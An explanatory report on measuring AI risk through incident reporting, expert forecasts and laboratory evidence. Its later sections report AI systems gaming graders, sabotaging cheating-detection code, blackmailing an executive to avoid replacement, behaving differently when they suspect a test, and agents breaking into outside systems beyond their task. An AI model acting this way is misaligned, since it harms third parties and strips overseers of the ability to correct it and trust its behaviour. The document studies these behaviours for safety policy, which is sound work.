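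In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The number of these incidents that developers reported to the state is unknown. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a confidential portal for reports from developers and the public. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the portal but does not give a count of reports. The text on CounselStack, a legal database, shows that the reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot request them.

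The office must publish its first annual summary by January 1, 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of deadlines, shows no summary filed yet. The summary will contain only anonymised totals. A total of zero could mean that developers had no serious incidents, that their incidents fell outside the definition, or that they failed to comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

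Even if every developer complied, there would be gaps, because only developers of frontier models have a duty to report. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a computer worm that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026. The worm ran on models that anyone can download, and it changed its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer required to report it. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build with them.

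### Counting users' posts

The Loss of Control Observatory tries to fill some of these gaps from public sources. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from AISI. Since November 2025, it has collected posts on X in which users describe AI systems acting outside their control. It logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

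The monthly count is the product of several things:

**cases logged = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents that users post about × share of those posts that the project finds**

Only the second term measures how often AI systems misbehave. Suppose that from one month to the next, people use AI agents 20% more and become 60% more likely to post when something goes wrong. The number of reports would rise by 92% (1.2 × 1.6 = 1.92) even if the systems misbehaved at the same rate as before. People may well have become more likely to post in July, because the Hugging Face break-in was in the news for the second half of the month. Some of the increase may still reflect more misbehavior, since GPT-5.6 Sol's file deletions also drew attention that month.

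The count also gives very different events equal weight. In one case, an AI agent called OpenClaw removed another gym member from a waiting list to get its user a place in a morning class. This was unfair to the other member, but far less serious than breaking into a company. The method misses incidents that users did not notice and nearly everything that happens inside AI companies.

The Observatory is more useful for finding new kinds of misbehaviour than for measuring a trend. One well-documented case can show that a kind of misbehaviour happens outside the laboratory. To measure a trend, researchers would need to check a random sample of AI sessions every month by the same method, so that they knew how many sessions the incidents came from. OpenAI did something similar when it reviewed the records of a training run behind the research model and found that agents probed off-limits systems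 more often as training went on.

### What a clean record can rule out

An absence of catastrophes is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that 36 months pass without one, and that the probability p of a catastrophe is the same every month. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)³⁶. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

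**(1 − p)³⁶ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/36) ≈ 8%**

At 8% a month, a catastrophe would happen about once a year on average. Three years without one therefore rule out only a level of risk that hardly anyone would accept. The record alone can't show that the true rate is far lower, though other evidence may.

Waiting longer without a catastrophe adds evidence of safety very slowly. In the first worked example of the break-even rule, a $50 million precaution that halved the risk of a $100 billion loss was worth taking if the probability of that loss was above 0.1%. If that is a yearly probability, it would take almost 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the risk was below 0.1%.

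The calculation also sets the upper limit too low, because the rate changes when the models do. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for about three months by early December 2026. If we count only those months as experience with models of its ability, the upper limit is 63% a month, which is too high to be reassuring.

A good record can easily conceal a rising risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monthly probability of a catastrophe starts at 0.1% and doubles every six months. There is a 68% chance that nothing happens in the first three years, in which case the record would look the same as it would in a safe world. But the monthly probability for the next six months would be 6.4%, which gives a 33% chance of a catastrophe in that half-year.

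Catastrophes are hard to miss, but a clean record on smaller incidents may only mean that nobody looked for them or reported them. If each incident independently has a one-in-five chance of becoming public, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that ten incidents all stay hidden. The German wiki incident stayed hidden for months even though the agents were writing on a public website.

### Near misses in aviation

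Airlines faced a similar problem decades ago because crashes are too rare to be the main source of lessons. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

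The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports. The FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes, and a pilot who broke a rule by mistake can usually avoid a penalty by reporting within ten days. Separately, operators must immediately notify accident investigators of certain dangerous events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt.

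A case similar to TWA's occurred in AI in 2026, with a better outcome. According to Matias and Zhang, other developers looked for similar incidents after OpenAI's disclosure and quickly found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A duty to report near misses could have prompted that search earlier.

Incident reporting has advantages in aviation that it lacks in AI. Pilots fly similar aircraft along the same routes every day, so other crews can often learn directly from one crew's mistake. AI models change every few months, and an incident with one may be weak evidence about its successor. Pilots can also report on their own behalf, whereas an AI engineer who reports an incident exposes their employer. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only some of these reports.

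NASA warns that the incident reports it receives cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. AI regulators would have to treat voluntary reports with the same caution.

### The case against wide reporting duties

One objection to requiring a report of every incident is that officials could spend their time on trivia and miss another serious incident like the one involving Hugging Face. Most of the cheating that OpenAI found in its models consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident reports among the design choices that California has to make early.

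Legislators can limit irrelevant reports by naming specific events that must be reported, such as access to another organisation's systems without permission or theft of a model's weights. The break-even rule also favours reporting even when most reports prove unhelpful. If a report costs $50,000 in staff time and reduces the probability of a $1 billion harm by 1% of its original value, the report is worth writing whenever that original value exceeds 0.5%.

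Liability is a more serious problem. California's attorney general began an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and members of Congress demanded company records. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that share more face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. Requiring every developer to report would reduce that disadvantage, but it could also give companies a reason to do fewer risk assessments, or do them badly, because they would have to report whatever they found. Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for the assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports.

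Aviation's protection from penalties would be hard to copy in full. Pilots who report near misses have usually harmed nobody, but an AI incident can have victims, such as Hugging Face, which had private data to protect. A compromise would be to bar the use of a report as evidence against the company that filed it, but let victims sue using other evidence.

No rule can fully reconcile keeping incident reports confidential with sharing them widely. A useful report may describe an unrepaired software flaw or a trade secret, so companies will hold back if they expect it to leak. But other developers can't learn from a report that stays in one state office. Removing names works when thousands of pilots send reports, but it works much less well with a handful of AI companies, because readers could probably guess which one had the incident. Arnold and Llerena want states to share reports with federal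 agencies, and they criticise state laws that restrict this.

Short reporting deadlines can also take staff away from containing an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where this is a danger, a developer should send a simple notice first and a full report after dealing with the problem. OpenAI could have sent such a notice on July 5, when its staff found the compromised service but did not yet know how the agents had compromised it.

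## Expert judgement and forecasts

The break-even rule requires a probability even for a catastrophe that has never happened, and counting incidents can't provide one. The usual substitute is to ask experts. How much weight their answers deserve depends on how they are asked and whether anyone has checked the same experts' predictions against what happened.

### Four ways of asking

An open survey puts the same questions to a large group and reports the spread of answers. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts got replies from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those it invited. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The survey asked another random group of respondents how likely the same outcome was to result from a failure to control advanced AI, and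 their median answer was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways the first outcome could happen, so its probability can't be higher, and the wording probably explains the gap.

The choice between mean and median matters even more. The mean answer to the broader question was about 16%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. If every respondent is equally credible, the mean is the right figure to use in the break-even rule.

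Survey results are also easy to misreport. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) says one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, which is a share of people, but the summary gives a probability, saying respondents saw a 20% chance of catastrophe within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to be corrected for a related mistake. The institute had asked its panel what share of members would later pick each of several scenarios as closest to reality, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities.

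Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This is a preference rather than a forecast, because someone could hold it whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 2% or at 50%.

In a forecasting tournament, participants make predictions, argue about them and revise them, usually with prizes for accuracy. According to its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the largest one on existential risk took place in 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 3% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.1% and 0.38%, and months of argument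 barely narrowed the gap between the groups.

The two groups also disagreed about the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic would kill more than 1% of the world's population by 2100. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the median biorisk expert's estimate was 10.25%, higher than the estimates of about nine in ten superforecasters.

A Delphi panel is smaller and more controlled. Experts answer alone, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, then answer again, so that nobody defers to the most senior person. In an experiment at RAND in the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. The final answers, after some adjustments by the researchers, ranged from 167 to 360. This shows that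 the experts influenced each other, but not that their answers became more accurate.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who are usually right. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes structured methods of this kind as standard in high-stakes fields such as nuclear safety. Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers only the researchers know. For each question, they give a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges will contain about 18 of the true values. An overconfident expert's ranges might contain only 10, and that expert's answer to the real question will then get little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight.

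Suppose three experts put a risk at 1%, 4% and 20%, and their estimates are weighted 0.7, 0.3 and 0 based on their results on test questions. The weighted estimate is 1.9%, while a simple average would be 8.3%. For AI, it is difficult to find test questions that resemble the real one. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may be no better than others at predicting what criminals will do with the models.

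### From a ransomware gang to a dollar figure

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and convened a human panel for one of them. In that scenario, a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public web application. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

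The researchers first estimated the yearly damage without AI:

**gangs × attacks per gang × chance of success × damage per success**

To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers started with about 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size, that 80 of the 200 attacked small companies, and that 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a software flaw, so they reduced the 32 to roughly ten gangs, with a plausible range from one to 40. Three rough methods gave 150, 350 and 400 attacks per gang each year, and the researchers chose 200.

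To estimate the chance of success, they divided the attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assumed that the gang had to succeed at every step. The easier steps included collecting the data (90%), controlling the malware remotely (90%) and the final encryption (80%). The chance of completing all three is only 65%, and the estimate for the whole chain was 6.4%. A successful attack would cost the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The total is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

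The panel then estimated how AI would change these numbers. The researchers had approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts looked at hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each task, estimated every factor for attackers whose AI could solve tasks up to that difficulty. For each estimate they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says this procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence. After a discussion led by superforecasters, the experts answered again. A computer then drew random values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them, repeating this many times to get a distribution of total damage.

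The study's detailed dollar figures come from a cheaper version in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. With the best AI of October 2025, the most likely damage was $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks, the most likely figure was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human experts expected larger increases, some more than ten times as large.

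A measure that cost $50 million a year and halved the damage from these attacks would break even if the mean annual damage were $100 million. The most likely figure for the AI of 2025 is almost exactly $100 million, but the distribution has such a long upper tail that its mean is well above the most likely value. The measure would therefore probably be worth its cost, although nobody could be confident that it would pay for itself in any particular year.

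Some answers were careless. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The model also assumes that attackers get past all of the AI's safeguards and that defenders do not adapt, so it may overstate the damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The pattern of disagreement may be more useful. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, than about the chance of completing each step, and hacking benchmarks can't settle disagreements about how many criminals there are.

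### Current estimates

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest study of AI and pandemic risk. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. GPT-6 Astra later scored 55.78% on that test.

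The experts thought that precautions would greatly reduce the risk. They estimated the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If such an epidemic costs $1 trillion, that reduction would avoid an expected loss of $8.5 billion a year.

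A conditional forecast can be a poor guide to what people will think once the condition is met. An expert's overall estimate of 0.3% should already allow for the chance that AI would pass the virology test. If a pass would raise the risk to 1.5%, the expert can't have thought a pass more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists by April 2025, so the overall estimate should have risen to about 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a different group later that year, the median for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%. The groups and definitions differed, so this is only suggestive. Still, a government that based a tripwire on the first study's 1.5% might find that experts no longer believed that figure.

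The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys several hundred specialists. In its ninth round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and contrasts them with a 25% chance of human extinction that it attributes to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei's phrase was that things might go "really, really badly", which could cover much more than extinction.

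| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Same | 2.1% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
| Biology and biosecurity experts | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 in 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |

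### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose one person gives an event a 2% chance and another gives it 30%. If it happens, the first scores (0.02 − 1)², or 0.96, and the second scores 0.49. If it does not, they score 0.0004 and 0.09. A sensible forecast can score badly on a single question, so a fair comparison needs many questions.

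A good median score can hide a few bad misses. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports the results of ten expert forecasters, hired by the forecasting site Metaculus, on 157 questions. Their median score was an excellent 0.0225 (lower is better), but their mean was 0.157, because they were nearly right on most questions and very wrong on some. For catastrophic risks, the rare misses matter most.

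The Brier score also gives forecasters little reason to distinguish a small risk from none. Someone who believes a risk is 1% and reports 1% can expect a score of 0.0099. Reporting 0% instead raises the expected score only to 0.01. But in the first worked example of the break-even rule, a precaution against a $100 billion loss became worthwhile at a risk of 0.1%, so it would be worth taking at 1% but not at 0%.

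One-off catastrophes never provide enough outcomes to score forecasts of them. For example, the forecasts for a major human-caused epidemic were 0.3% and 1.5% a year. A year without one is only about 1.2% more likely if the lower forecast is right, so it would take almost 250 such years to favour that forecast by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by only 5 to 1. If humans went extinct, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts of extinction.

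AI models can now produce forecasts much faster than a panel. In September 2026, the institute launched a dashboard on which several frontier models continually update their estimates of catastrophic risk. The institute says the best models approach superforecasters' accuracy. Both the models and human forecasters have been scored only on questions with known answers, so their records don't show how accurately they estimate catastrophic risk.

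### The record on AI progress

Most forecasters have underestimated AI. In the pandemic study, most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but o3 did so within months of the survey. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025, which gave the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84.

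A forecast can also score well and still greatly underestimate the speed of progress. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). These are seven famous problems in mathematics, one of which had already been solved. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of 60%. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the remaining six. That gives the 60% forecast a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though the proof came little more than one year into the 15 years the forecast covered.

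Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is some reason to take the leaders' predictions seriously, but less than it seems, because the questions all concerned the same burst of progress. Anyone who habitually predicts rapid change would have done well on them, even with poor judgement.

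Forecasters made the opposite mistake about AI's effect on beginners' laboratory work. Before Active Site reported the results of its trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median virologist expected 40% of the participants with AI to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. The groups were small, so the comparison between them is noisy, but the virologists' knowledge of laboratory work did not seem to make their forecasts more accurate.

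Forecasters therefore underestimated the models and overestimated what beginners would achieve with them. These errors can partly cancel in an estimate that multiplies several steps, but not reliably. It would be better to ask AI researchers what models will soon be able to do, and people with good forecasting records what users will achieve with them.

The estimates of the most accurate forecasters do not settle the dispute about the size of the risk. The 15 people who best predicted the trial's results put the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. That difference is much smaller than the disagreement within the group, where a quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more.

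### From judgement to trigger

Article 90 of the EU's AI Act gives expert warnings a formal role. A scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

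It is easy to show "reason to suspect" but harder to show a "concrete identifiable risk." A survey that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% would not show such a risk, because it does not connect the danger to a particular model. A test result might, if the panel also explained how the tested model could cause harm.

After an alert, the Commission may request documents and do its own evaluation of the model. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. The standard of evidence is therefore higher when the burden on the developer is greater, as the break-even rule suggests. An alert is weaker than a true tripwire because the Commission does not have to act on it. The Commission can also request information without an alert. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert, so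 outsiders cannot easily tell how much influence the panel has.

Insurers could provide another kind of judgement. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Hemenway (2026), in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*, explains that ordinary commercial policies covered terrorism before September 2001. Insurers then withdrew that cover, and in 2002 Congress created a programme in which the government shares the largest losses.

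The US terrorism risk insurance programme (TRIA) has never paid a claim, but it still produces loss estimates. *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026) describes a Treasury scenario in which a hybrid cyberattack on data centres in Virginia causes $14.6 billion in insured losses. About 88% of those losses fall under a type of coverage that the programme was not designed to handle, a gap that officials can fix before an attack.

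An AI version would mainly improve the estimate of L, the size of the loss. It could show whether a plausible attack would pass the $1 billion threshold in state laws. It would not give p, because insurers would be told to assume that the disaster happens. An actual premium does reflect p, but only if an insurer is willing to sell the policy. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are pulling back from AI. If they exclude it from their policies, their estimates of *insured* losses will fall even though the damage would be just as great, so the Treasury would also have to ask about uninsured losses and deaths.

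### Selection, interests and false precision

Experts who answer surveys may not represent their field. Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part, and people who think a danger is serious are more likely to specialise in it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-known failure. A partial remedy is to ask several kinds of people and see whether their disagreement affects the decision. Suppose a $50 million measure would reduce the yearly risk of an epidemic costing $1 trillion by a tenth. The measure is worth its cost if the epidemic's yearly probability is above 0.05%. The median expert and the median superforecaster would both approve it, but the quarter of forecasters who said 0.005% or less would not.

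Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Company leaders can attract investment by predicting rapid progress, and safety researchers can attract funding by predicting danger. The AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI developers. This protects the panel's credibility but excludes many people who have worked with the newest models. The panel could take evidence from company staff who declare their interests, but leave them out of the final judgement.

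Critics also object that a figure such as 6.4% looks like a measurement when it is a chain of guesses. Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts see where they disagree, which is difficult when everyone says "unlikely". This is a good reason to publish the numbers with their ranges, but not to base a tripwire on a single number. Among the 65 forecasters who answered both of the institute's surveys about the laboratory trial, the median risk of a major outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A tripwire at 0.25% would have been triggered by the first survey but not the second, although 30 of the forecasters had not changed their estimates.

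## Risks that cannot be observed before they occur

Researchers cannot measure the accuracy of a forecast of a catastrophe that has never happened, and they cannot safely stage some catastrophes to get better evidence. The main example is a loss of control of an AI model that people cannot reverse, perhaps because copies of the model are running on computers nobody can find. An engineered pandemic raises some of the same problems.

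### Why some harms resist demonstration

Engineers often learn how a machine fails by making it fail. They crash a car with dummies inside, fix the design and crash another. This works because losing a test car is acceptable, a car behaves the same in a test as on the road, and the cars they crash have the same design as the ones people will buy.

A lasting loss of control meets none of these conditions. The first full case would be irreversible by definition, so nobody could use it to improve the next design.

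The model may also behave differently when tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, that models without the flaw always pass a certain test, and that 80% of flawed models also pass because they recognise that they are being tested. A pass lowers the probability of a flaw only from 10% to about 8%. Passing twenty independent tests of this kind would lower it to about 0.1%. But if the same 80% of flawed models recognise every test, the probability after twenty passes is still about 8%.

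A dangerous model may not exist yet, and the behavior of a model too weak to keep control of anything is little evidence of what a stronger one would do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a lot to gain. A weak model may never be in either position.

Sometimes a test could cause the harm it is meant to detect. To find out whether a model would take over critical systems if it could, testers would have to give it a real chance to do so. Virologists had a similar problem in 2011, when two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They proved that such a virus was possible by creating one. Flu researchers then paused this kind of work for about a year while governments and scientists argued over whether the knowledge justified the danger.

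| Obstacle | Lasting loss of control | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| The first full case is irreversible | People may never regain control | Outbreaks end, but nobody can undo the deaths |
| Behaviour changes under test | A model may recognise the test | A pathogen cannot, but an attacker can hide |
| The dangerous model may not exist yet | Probably true of current models | Less clear, since models already outscore virologists on written tests |
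| The test is the harm | Testers would have to give the model real power | Testers would have to release a pathogen |

These obstacles prevent researchers from testing the whole harm, but parts of it can be tested, as in uplift trials and on AISI's cyber ranges. The ranges don't show whether a model would break into a network unasked or whether people could recover afterwards, so evidence on those questions has to be indirect.

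### The argument from mechanism

One kind of indirect evidence is an argument that the way developers train models tends to produce the danger. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a detailed version in 2022. It has roughly six premises:

1. Developers train models partly by having people or automated graders score their work, and by strengthening whatever led to high scores.
2. Graders make mistakes, so some work that scores well is not what the developer wanted.
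3. Training therefore strengthens gaming (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) wherever gaming scores better than honest work.
4. More capable models find more ways to game the graders, and get better at telling when someone would notice.
5. These habits carry over to situations outside training, including ones in which a model could weaken the people and systems that oversee it.
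6. A sufficiently capable model with such habits could cause a loss of control that people cannot reverse.

Few researchers dispute the first three. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were apparently looking for the answers to a test.

Catching more cheating may not solve the problem. Suppose honest work earns 70 points, and gaming earns 100 if undetected and 0 if caught. If graders look closely at half of the tasks, a model that always works honestly averages 70 and one that always games averages 50, so training discourages indiscriminate gaming. But a model that games only the unchecked tasks averages 85. If it can tell which tasks those are, training favours selective gaming over honesty.

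Developers can respond by making checks unpredictable, fixing the tasks that models can game, or rewarding honesty directly. If the model in this example could not tell which tasks would be checked, honest work would be its better strategy. It is unclear how well these measures will work as models become more capable.

The step from gaming tests to undermining overseers is much more controversial. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens certain habits of thought but does not have to become something a model wants. A model might learn to exploit badly written coding tests and behave decently elsewhere. Models also learn from human writing, so their habits could resemble human ones, including an ordinary dislike of harming people. The reply is that a model could undermine its overseers without wanting power in general, if it pursues narrow tasks with too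 little regard for the limits on it.

The last premise depends on opportunity as well as skill. Companies can restrict what models can access, and people would fight back if they noticed a takeover in progress.

If someone accepts the first three premises and thinks each of the other three is only 10% likely, given the ones before it, the probability that all six hold is 0.1%. That is the break-even point for the $50 million precaution against a $100 billion loss. At 50% each, the probability is 12.5%. The argument doesn't establish which figure is closer or when the loss would occur. If it is right, though, gaming should appear in training and sometimes spread to other behaviour, and laboratory studies can test both predictions.

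### Laboratory demonstrations

The most relevant study is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. (A model is misaligned if it acts in ways its developer did not intend and would object to.) They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

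Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting helped more. It kept cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The study supports both the premise that gaming can spread and the objection that developers may be able to stop it spreading.

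Aengus Lynch and colleagues, also writing for Anthropic in 2025, tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a variant with instructions to consider whether the scenario was a test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was a test.

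In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tried to train such behaviour away. The training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 secretly broke rules in a set of artificial scenarios from 13% to 0.4%. However, the retrained model mentioned more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced misbehaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

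Critics usually object that researchers contrive these situations. The blackmail scenario presented the affair and the replacement plan together and left the model few other ways to act. MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately gave their model the knowledge of how to cheat. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, compared research on scheming AI to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They criticized many studies of scheming for lacking a proper control condition and for describing models in terms of beliefs and desires without testing simpler explanations.

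This is a good reason not to treat the headline rates as forecasts. A 96% blackmail rate in a scenario built to produce blackmail does not show how often it would happen in an office. Contrived tests can still reveal weaknesses, as crash tests do for cars. The demonstrations show that misbehaviour is possible and, where the researchers changed one condition at a time, what makes it more likely. The training study is stronger evidence than the blackmail study because it compared different training methods and used tasks from real training.

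### Precursors in real systems

A precursor is a smaller or incomplete version of the feared event that nobody staged. In one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of the 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%. This rate comes from one hacking challenge with safeguards off, so it does not show how often the model would take such actions in ordinary use.

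Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems, all during tests built by one external partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January 2026, until August because the first search had missed a set of records.

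The company then scanned about 481 million records and found the same four cases but no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but even a scan this large could have missed some, because a scan that catches only 47% of such cases would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finding all four. The second stage also relied on Claude to review records of Claude's own behaviour.

The interpretation of these cases is disputed. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later walked this statement back. The wording comes from a list of criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) instead attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated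 reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The second explanation is more convincing. The configuration error explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they continued if there were signs that the systems were real. It also doesn't explain AISI's case, where internet access was intentional. Still, a model that ignores limits to finish an exercise is different from one that seeks lasting control. The precursors are good evidence that models sometimes ignore limits while pursuing a task, but much weaker evidence for the final premise of the mechanism argument.

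The warning signs of an engineered pandemic are mostly evidence of people's intentions. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Dario Amodei says Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. If so, some users are at least interested in such weapons, but the blocked requests don't show whether any of those users could have succeeded.

### Safety cases

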